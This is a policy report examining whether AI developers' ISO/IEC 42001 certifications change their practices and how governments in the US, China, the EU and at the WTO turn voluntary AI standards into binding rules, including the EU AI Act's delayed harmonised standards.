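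The 2024 figures come from IAF CertSearch, an international database. A rule in force since October 2024 requires certification bodies to use it, which may explain much of the increase. Coverage is probably still uneven, since Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, announced in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it would not enforce the rule.

Even a perfect count of certificates would measure only how widely a standard had spread. The strongest evidence that ISO 14001 works comes from American plants around 2001, but in 2024 the United States held less than 1% of the world's certificates and China held 56%. The count wouldn't show whether the standard has the same effect under Chinese regulators and auditors.

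### Which conditions carry over to AI

Independent audits probably help. Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits discouraged plants from shirking. But audits didn't prevent the hollow certification that Aravind and Christmann found, and a firm can look for the most lenient auditor. According to Li and colleagues, aircraft and car manufacturers typically guard against this by rejecting ISO 9001 certificates from unaccredited bodies.

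An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 is harder than an environmental audit. An environmental auditor can compare a plant's filters with its permit, but an AI auditor often has to judge whether a developer's risk assessment was thorough, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the need for demanding buyers, as Microsoft's rules for its suppliers show. Customers' requirements do lead firms to seek certification. In a 2012 industry survey cited by Li and colleagues, 32% of respondents sought it because customers required it, and 13% to satisfy regulators. But Li and colleagues also report that firms responding to outside pressure may do only the minimum, whereas firms that want to improve their own operations tend to apply a standard more thoroughly. A buyer who wants safer AI would therefore have to check the supplier's practices as well as its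 certificate.

Public disclosure is much weaker in AI than it was for the facilities in the compliance study, which all reported their toxic emissions to a public inventory that neighbours and campaigners could check. Facilities were more likely to seek certification where residents were better educated. The predicted probability was 3.0% in areas well above the average for education and 1.6% in areas well below it. Potoski and Prakash suggest that better-educated residents may be more able to use the information or may care more about pollution.

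AI has no comparably complete record of the harm that each developer's systems cause. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company passed an audit but not what the auditor found. Without a record of harm, researchers would find it hard to repeat the ISO 14001 studies for AI, because they would have no common outcome on which to compare certified and uncertified developers.

The presence of a regulator may matter most. Inspectors visited the average facility in the compliance study about once a year, and facilities inspected more often were more likely to join ISO 14001. So were facilities in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would still have worked under weaker laws.

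The law also gave companies specific requirements to meet. ISO 14001 did not set pollution limits or specify equipment, but clean air rules often did, so a plant manager who followed the standard could find out exactly what the plant had to do. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves similar gaps, but for many risks from advanced AI, no law yet fills them.

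## Have AI developers adopted the international standards?

Several of the largest AI developers now hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and at least four obtained theirs within about 15 months of the standard's publication. In their announcements, the developers mostly describe certification as confirming what they already did, and they don't mention delaying or withholding any model because of the standard.

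### Who holds a certificate

CEPA names six holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certification: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has the earliest dated announcement, according to *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (Patil). *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's certificate a month later. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate next. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) then announced one for the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page displays a certification badge but gives no date.

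| Company | Announced | What the company says is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2024 | Four AWS services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | 18 December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | Its AI management system |
| Microsoft | 25 March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, with Copilot Studio added later |
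| Microsoft | No date given | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI's models on Azure, and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | No date given | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| IBM | No date given | Granite language models |

Most of these descriptions concern products and services the companies sell. Google Cloud's ISO/IEC 42001 page, for example, lists services and doesn't mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. Anthropic mentions the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and developer access to its models.

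OpenAI's description is the broadest because it covers models as well as products, and the company's work as both a producer and a provider of AI. It doesn't specify whether this includes models that only OpenAI's staff use, or which products are covered. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table from July, shows which products are covered by each of several security and privacy certificates, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

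xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards the company refers to. A company can refer to a standard without passing an audit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, keeps a public registry of companies' security and AI credentials. Its 2025 listing for Anthropic includes ISO/IEC 42001, while its 2026 listing for xAI shows a questionnaire about security controls.

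CEPA's list includes neither Meta nor any Chinese developer. But CEPA doesn't present the list as complete, so their absence is only weak evidence that they have no certificate.

There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for 2024, the first full year after the standard was published. According to Global STD, that year's ISO Survey counted certificates for 16 other management standards. The software company Anaplan calls the list of certificate holders short, and the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed also described adoption as low.

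### What an auditor examines

IBM's certificate covers how it manages its Granite models, which other companies can download and use freely. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, explain that the auditor, Schellman, examined governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards. As part of its data practices, IBM tracks the origin and licence of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data, so an auditor can check whether the records exist and whether staff follow the rules for using the data.

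The process took less than three months and found no non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement of the standard). AWS's follow-up audit in November 2025 had no findings either. These results could mean that the companies manage AI well or that the standard is easy to satisfy, and outsiders who see only the results can't tell which. Companies also have little reason to announce a bad audit.

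According to Gauthier and Leist, certification does not require some of the most relevant safety work, such as stress tests against realistic threats and open benchmarks for safety and bias.

Suppose IBM trained a new Granite model that gave better instructions for making a poison than the previous one. An auditor could check whether IBM had assessed the risk, who had approved the release and whether they had recorded their reasons. But the standard sets no limit on such help, so IBM could release the model and keep its certificate.

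Auditors also limit what they promise. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality management system states that such audits rely on samples and that the certificate gives no assurance about the organisation's performance. The certificate is for ISO 9001 rather than ISO/IEC 42001, but audits for both standards examine a management system.

An ISO 42001 certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, according to *ISO 42001 standard*, a page from New Relic, a certified software company. A developer can release several models between audits. A customer can therefore infer something from the certificate about how the company is likely to handle a new model, but nothing about the model itself.

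Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover how customers use the product. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says businesses can use the certificate in their own assessment but must still hire an assessor to examine their use of Copilot. Microsoft also makes the audit report available, which gives buyers more to evaluate than the certificate alone.

### Why companies want one

Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, began using the standards partly because the law was unsettled. Its representative Alexandru Voica told CEPA that rigid laws such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep pace with AI. He said standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

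A company that sells in several countries can't easily predict which rules it will face. When CEPA published its article, the EU had postponed some of its requirements, the United States relied on existing laws and state rules, and Britain had no general AI law. Some statutes also reward companies that adopt a recognised standard. A management system is a reasonable hedge because most future rules will probably require somebody to assess risks and keep records. But CEPA warns that ISO/IEC 42001 can't replace the European standard written for the AI Act, so the hedge is only partial.

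Companies also adopt the standards to satisfy customers. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reports that customers and auditors want proof that suppliers manage AI responsibly, and it presents its certificate as a way to simplify their checks. A bank that buys from dozens of AI suppliers can ask each for the same certificate instead of writing its own questions and judging the answers. The bank's auditors may then accept the certificates as evidence that it chose its suppliers carefully.

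Competition also seems to push companies to get certified. Anaplan argues that early certification distinguishes serious suppliers from those making empty claims. AWS announced that it was the first major cloud provider to be certified, IBM announced that it was the first major developer of open-source models to be certified, and Anthropic said it was one of the first frontier developers. This advantage shrinks as rivals get certified too. A company may then still need the certificate to avoid looking worse than the others, but it gains little by doing more than the auditor requires.

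### The weak position of a single buyer

A developer with many customers has less to fear from losing any one of them. If a small software company has 20 equally large customers and one threatens to leave unless the company gets certified, the company could lose 5% of its revenue. A model developer with 100,000 equally large customers would lose only 0.001% if one left.

Customers may also have few alternatives, because only a few companies make the most capable models. A bank that rejects one of those companies may have to accept a weaker product. And people who pay for a chatbot for personal use are unlikely to ask about the developer's management system.

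A shared standard partly makes up for this weakness, because thousands of buyers can demand the same thing without consulting each other. If customers who provide 30% of a developer's revenue all ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the developer has a strong reason to get it. A single company that resells models can have a similar influence. Microsoft, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models inside Copilot, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that outside suppliers must first go through security and privacy reviews.

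The effect of pressure from buyers depends as much on what they ask for as on how many of them ask. IBM earned its certificate in less than three months, so even moderate pressure could make certification worthwhile. Delaying a major model for extra safety tests could cost a developer far more, and most buyers would rather have the model sooner.

### Safety frameworks beside the international standards

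A frontier developer's safety framework bears more directly on dangerous models than its certificate does, because the framework links specific capabilities to specific safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards.

The main standards in this Oxford-led comparison were ISO 31000, which deals with risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies that approach to AI. Ziosi and colleagues also used standards on product safety and medical devices. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers more than risk management.

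Ziosi and colleagues compared what the documents required at each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to reducing the risks. This method shows only what companies have published. They acknowledge that a company may do things internally that its framework doesn't mention. It may also fail to do what its framework promises.

The frameworks and standards have a similar outline. Both make somebody responsible for managing risk, require an assessment before deciding on safeguards, and provide for later revisions. Some frameworks also let a developer use what it knows about a similar earlier model, as the medical standard does for devices. But that standard requires a systematic study of how the differences between two devices could cause harm, and it is unclear whether AI developers do this.

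In their frameworks, AI developers rarely explain why they chose their thresholds. Companies in several high-risk industries work with a numerical limit. In aviation, for instance, the limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI frameworks usually describe dangerous capabilities instead, with little information about how likely those capabilities are to cause harm or how many people they would affect.

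This makes different thresholds hard to compare. For example, a developer's "level 4" for biology might correspond to a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, while its "level 4" for cyberattacks corresponds to a 1-in-10 chance each year of one that kills 100. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year for biology and ten for cyberattacks, but both would have the same label. Real estimates would be very uncertain, so a developer may have good reason to avoid such precise figures, but it could still explain what it assumed about likelihood and severity.

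Many of the frameworks also start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should instead look widely for sources of harm and consider the limits of its knowledge. A developer that only checks its list could miss a new kind of danger. Meta's framework partly avoids this by including workshops with outside experts to look for emerging risks.

The standards lack some practices found in the frameworks. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, and risk management standards rarely call for outside tests like those in OpenAI's framework. Some frameworks also use quick early tests to decide when a model needs a fuller examination. Google's provides for testing a model with the additional software users are likely to give it, because a model can often do more with that software. Meta's links its thresholds to decisions to stop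 development, withhold the model or release it. Ziosi and colleagues found few equivalents in the general standards, which were written before today's general-purpose models and are reviewed by ISO only every five years.

They recommend combining the structure of the standards with the more specific measures in the frameworks. That seems sensible, but their comparison suggests that international risk standards had little influence on the frameworks. A company that had followed ISO/IEC 23894 closely would probably have explained how it measured likelihood and severity. Anthropic did borrow from outside the AI industry, but from the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials.

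The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the comparison, published *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* in April 2026. The state of the art is hard to determine when companies use different thresholds for the same risk, and a committee can't easily standardise a practice that developers haven't agreed on.

### Whether certification changed anything

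A company can get certified by relabeling its existing practices, adding procedures, or even changing a decision about training or releasing a model. Most of the public evidence suggests that companies relied on existing practices. Anthropic wrote that its certificate built on earlier work, including a safety framework it had already published and updated. Microsoft's overview describes Copilot's certificate in similar terms.

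The consulting firm EY, which Microsoft hired to help prepare Copilot for certification, reports in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* that Microsoft assessed the likely effects of new features, tested them for harmful output and monitored them after release. Product teams also had members responsible for AI risks. EY mainly checked these practices against the standard.

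Companies have a motive to say that auditors confirmed their good practice, because this helps sales and admitting that auditors had uncovered poor safeguards would be embarrassing. The public accounts may therefore understate how much the companies changed.

Between Copilot's 2025 and 2026 audits, Microsoft introduced a structured way to identify possible harms before release and began to match the seniority of reviewers to a feature's potential impact, according to Help Net Security. The standard may have encouraged these changes, since it requires a company to keep improving its management system. But Copilot also gained models from a second developer during this period, and Microsoft might have revised its reviews for that reason alone. Separating the two causes would require comparing Copilot with similar Microsoft products that had not been certified.

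EY says its work with Microsoft continued after certification and led to practical initiatives, and it calls the standard a catalyst. But EY sells this kind of advice and describes itself as Microsoft's alliance partner, so it benefits from presenting certification as useful.

Typeface, which builds products on other companies' models, describes a stricter procedure in which it tests for bias, fairness and robustness at mandatory checkpoints and doesn't release a configuration that fails. It says the standard helped it formalise something it already believed. If Typeface enforces the checkpoints, they limit what it can release. But they apply to how Typeface uses a model and don't restrict the company that trained it.

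The announcements from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic don't describe any decision that changed because of ISO/IEC 42001, such as a company stopping a training run because it couldn't meet one of the standard's requirements. This may have happened without the public learning of it, since companies don't always explain why they delay a model. But it probably hasn't happened often, because the standard sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

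## Do governments write voluntary AI standards into binding rules?

Governments outside the EU have seldom made international AI standards binding. Colorado came closest with a 2024 statute that named ISO/IEC 42001, but repealed it before it took effect. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they use standards but lets them decide which to follow. Public buyers and courts can also give force to a standard, but there is little sign yet that they have done so for AI.

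### California's duty to explain

California's *SB 53* (2025) made safety frameworks, which several developers already published voluntarily, mandatory for large AI companies. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

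The first of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standard or require developers to adopt one. A developer could probably comply by writing that it reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 but didn't adopt it because it found nothing there about biological weapons.

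The clause has more force when combined with a developer's duty to comply with its own framework. If a developer writes in its framework that it will keep its research division certified against ISO/IEC 42001, it breaks the law by letting the certificate lapse. But if it writes only that it "takes account of" the standard, the state has almost nothing to enforce.

A developer therefore has a reason to promise little. It can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

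In other respects the law goes further than a certificate. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company must not retaliate. This should make it more likely that someone exposes a developer whose safety practices exist only on paper.

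The framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Customers have almost no influence over these models. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for them, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries, and the developer can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why the law takes this approach. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check what they say. In November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues still listed the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California had to make.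 Developers therefore wrote their first frameworks without a settled rule on how specific to be, including about standards.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency alone is not enough. For example, every developer could satisfy SB 53's standards clause by truthfully explaining that it followed no international standard.

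### Audits without an agreed method

Other states have copied California's approach. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Several bills in Congress would add federal requirements, but none has become law.

Developers are already adjusting to the state laws. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a new governance framework, designed to match the laws of all three states, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. A statute can evidently lead a frontier developer to change what it publishes within months, but there is no comparable evidence for ISO/IEC 42001.

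The audits may give standards bodies an opening, because auditors need to know what to examine and how. California hasn't settled those questions either. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

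Auditors in Illinois could use SC 42's proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming for part of their work. If the committee approved the project in April 2026 and development takes the usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would be published between October 2027 and April 2029. The first audits could therefore begin before it is published, in which case auditors would have to use something else.

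Federal documents also have a stronger position in California's law than international ones do. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's reporting rules. The legislature gave no such role to ISO or IEC. From January 2027, state officials must advise each year on whether the law's definitions reflect widely accepted national and international standards. They must consider thresholds in international standards, but align with a federal definition wherever that fits the law's purpose.

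### A legal defence for companies that follow a standard

A government can also leave a standard voluntary and reward the companies that follow it. The Colorado General Assembly tried this in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan.

Under that law, a company using such a system needed a programme for managing the risk of discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the law. Whether it was reasonable also depended on the company's size, how it used the system and how sensitive the data were. If the company met all its duties under that part of the law, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, although the Attorney General could present evidence that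 it had not.

A separate provision gave companies a defence after a violation. To use it, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a company had to discover and fix the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative.

For example, suppose a bank tested its lending model and found that it unlawfully rejected older applicants. If the bank corrected the model and followed the two texts, it could defend itself against the state's lawsuit. If it ignored the test result, it could not use this defence, even if it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The defence thus rewarded companies for finding and correcting their own faults.

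The law never took effect. The legislature postponed its start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June. The developer xAI challenged the law in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

The replacement law focuses on telling people when an automated system affects a decision about them and letting them challenge the result. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) confirms that the new law removes the protection for companies that follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

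Even the original law would have had a limited effect on frontier developers. It excluded general chatbots that had a policy against harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in decisions in areas like housing or employment. It placed the duty to run a risk programme on the companies using a system, often the developer's customers. A bank might therefore have asked its model supplier for a certificate, but the law did not require the bank to ask for one.

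Texas has kept its version. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that uses certain methods to discover its own violation. One is an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, but the law doesn't name it.

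The Texas defence also gives companies only a weak incentive to follow a framework. A company can use it without following one if it finds a violation through user feedback or testing. Most of the law's prohibitions cover only intentional conduct, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves, so few serious developers would expect to need the defence.

### Government purchasing

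Several general rules push public agencies to write standards into their contracts. Cihon notes that public buyers in the EU must use European or international standards where they exist, and that an optional WTO agreement on government procurement encourages its members to do the same. A 1995 US law directs federal agencies to use standards from consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this would be impractical or unlawful.

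These rules leave officials with a lot of discretion. Cihon examined in detail how the US Department of Defense buys software, where each project manager decides whether to use a standard. A manager who wants one cites it in the request for proposals, includes it in the contract and later checks the supplier's work against it. The department tells managers using ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard on managing complex engineering projects, to remove requirements that don't suit the project. Two suppliers working under the same standard can therefore have different obligations.

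This flexibility could help with AI, because an agency buying a system to sort its post doesn't need the same tests as one buying a system to find weaknesses in military networks. But it also makes a standard's influence depend on whether individual buyers understand AI well enough to choose the right requirements. None of these general rules requires companies to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to sell AI to a government. Microsoft's rules for its own suppliers are more specific on this point.

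Government purchasing strengthens a standard only when the buyer wants what the standard requires, and contracts can also work against safety rules. California's law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. For instance, a military contract that required a developer to keep a model's abilities secret could override part of the state's disclosure duty.

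### Evidence of reasonable care

American courts sometimes accept non-binding standards as evidence in negligence cases. In *McComish v. DeSoi*, a well-known 1964 case about a construction accident, the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider safety codes that did not legally bind the builder. The court explained that such codes illustrate accepted safety practice and can support an expert's opinion about what the builder should have done. The jury could still disagree with the codes.

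A company's own rules may carry less weight in court. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright*, a woman slipped on a puddle in an Indiana store, and the trial judge told the jury it could treat the company's employee manual as evidence of what reasonable care required. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2002. It reasoned that a company may set itself stricter rules than the law does, and that punishing it for this would discourage it from having rules at all.

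The same reasoning could apply to AI. An injured person might find it easier to rely on a standard from a recognised body, such as ISO/IEC 42001, than on a developer's safety framework, at least in states whose courts follow Indiana's approach. Experts from many organisations accepted the standard, whereas a safety framework records what one company chose to do.

No court appears to have decided an AI negligence case by treating ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework as evidence of reasonable care. This isn't surprising, because ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old and many lawsuits settle before any ruling. When such a case comes, the standard could help a claimant who complains that the developer never assessed a risk. It would do little to prove that an assessed risk was too high, because it sets no thresholds.

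Fear of being sued may lead businesses to follow voluntary standards before any court rules. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that businesses will keep using AI governance standards to show that they were careful, although the state no longer requires them to have a risk programme. The replacement law bars developers and the companies using their systems from shifting responsibility for discrimination onto each other by contract, so both have a reason to keep good records. This is a law firm's forecast about its potential clients, and it doesn't cover which standard they will choose.

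### What world trade rules require

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade contains the most general legal duty to use international standards. If a government regulates a product and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the government must use it as a basis for its rules. The agreement doesn't force a government to regulate, but it covers existing rules, so a new standard can expose an old regulation to challenge, as Cihon points out.

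A dispute over sardines shows that this duty can change regulations. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species of fish, which excluded a species that Peru exported. An international food standard allowed the name for other species if sellers added a description, such as the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002, and the EU changed its regulation.

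AI would be a harder case because the agreement makes exceptions for ineffective or unsuitable standards. Even in the sardines case, Peru had to prove that the food standard would work. Suppose a country banned the sale of AI models that scored above a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge. Another country might complain that the ban wasn't based on ISO/IEC 42001. The first country could reply, probably correctly, that a management standard with no limits on what a model can do would not achieve the ban's aim.

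Roberts and Ziosi say these exceptions lead governments to adopt different rules in practice. A government can also act first on urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security, as long as it immediately notifies the WTO and gives its reasons.

Governments rarely enforce the agreement through formal disputes. According to figures Cihon cites, by 2015 they had notified the WTO of about 25,000 national measures and raised 473 concerns about them, but had brought only six disputes. Some of the concerns may have led to quiet changes, so the number of disputes may understate the agreement's influence. Since the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, a government that loses a case can appeal to a body that can't hear it.

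It is also unclear whether the agreement covers most AI, because it applies to goods and not to services. A hospital scanner that contains AI is a good, but a language model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. Cihon reports that legal scholars disagree about whether the agreement covers digital products without a physical form. Alberto Oddenino argues that it could cover cybersecurity standards, since WTO members already discuss them in the committee that oversees it. Sam Fleuter argues that WTO rules treat digital products as services, which would put them outside the agreement. The WTO's separate agreement on services has only a much weaker provision on international standards.

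Even on the wider reading, the agreement covers only products and related processes, so it would exclude pure research. It might also exclude a duty like California's to manage catastrophic risks across a whole company. The trade rules therefore apply most clearly to product standards for AI in physical goods, where they have long been used, and least clearly to how a frontier developer trains and tests its models.

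### China's labels and America's national framework

China has done more than most countries to make AI standards compulsory, but it wrote the standards itself. Since 1 September 2025, online services there have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires both labels that people can notice and hidden labels in the file's data. China's national cybersecurity standards committee drafted it to accompany a regulation from the government's internet regulator.

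China adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, as the national standard GB/T 45081-2024, but the "T" marks it as a recommendation that companies may ignore. The standard China made compulsory is a domestic one about a specific feature that officials can check.

China doesn't seem to reject international standards in general. Cihon lists it with Brazil, India, Singapore and South Korea among the countries whose regulations refer to them, and a 2018 white paper from a Chinese government institute called for universal standards on AI safety. The government more likely used a national committee because it wanted precise rules by a particular date and could set the content and the deadline itself.

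American lawmakers have a similar reason to prefer NIST's documents, because the US government controls what they say. The Colorado and Texas laws both named the NIST framework, but only Colorado's named ISO/IEC 42001. Since Colorado's repeal, the Texas defence is the only one of these still in force, and under it international standards have to qualify as alternatives.

National and international standards are less separate than the names in the statutes suggest, because national bodies borrow from international committees. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and its definition of an AI system partly from SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. A Texas company that follows NIST's documents is already using some of the committee's work. So far, though, mostly vocabulary has reached American law this way, which helps people describe a risk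 in the same terms but doesn't oblige a developer to reduce it.

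## What happened when the EU tied its AI law to unfinished standards?

The EU gives standards a larger role in its AI law than California or Texas does. It has postponed the law's main duties by as much as 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. By early December 2026, only one standard carried the legal benefit that the AI Act offers companies for following standards.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

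Since 1985, the EU has limited many of its product laws to broad requirements and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether somebody can repay a loan. For example, the Act requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify that level.

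Standards fill such gaps in five steps:

1. The Commission, which is the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular duties in the law. For the AI Act it named ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings and explain the law, but they don't write the text.
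3. National standards bodies collect public comments on each draft, a stage called the public enquiry. They normally hold a formal vote on the final text before CEN and CENELEC publish it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. Its checklist asks, for instance, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether somebody else could reproduce the tests.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

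A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the standard is cited, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the law. This is called the presumption of conformity, and the Commission describes it as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring program is inaccurate. If the company followed a cited standard on accuracy, the authority would have to show that the program broke the law anyway. Without such a standard, the company would have to show that its own way of measuring accuracy was good enough.

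A Commission spokesman said in April 2025 that the standards "are not mandatory" but would make compliance much easier, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. Few companies seem likely to comply without them, because doing so costs more and they can't be sure that an authority will accept the result. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who follows JTC 21 closely, gives the example of the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Before those rules had harmonised standards, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their own products.

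### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission first requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline and said they would finish in 2026. The Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of August 2025 when it updated the request that June, and they missed it too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

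In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which they explained in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

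These measures saved time by reducing outsiders' influence. Someone who spotted a mistake during the enquiry might see it corrected only in the second version, even though companies could already gain the presumption of conformity by following the first. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry and that anyone could comment during it.

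JTC 21 also put strict time limits on resolving comments. By February 2026 its work had sped up significantly, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

By then the Commission had stopped relying on the committee to finish in time. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments to the Act that would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether standards were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed to postpone the duties but chose fixed dates. Parliament voted for the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have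 begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

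Some effects of the postponement will outlast it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant start date. Under the original schedule, the rules would have covered a hiring program launched in spring 2027 from its first day. Now the program is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. AI products change often, so many exemptions may be short, but companies have a reason to keep old designs.

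### The one standard that counts

CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, in June 2026 and published it in July. It sets out how a provider of high-risk AI should run its quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records it uses to make sure its products comply. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

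The other requested standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's timeline. On 2 December, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act and mentioned no second one.

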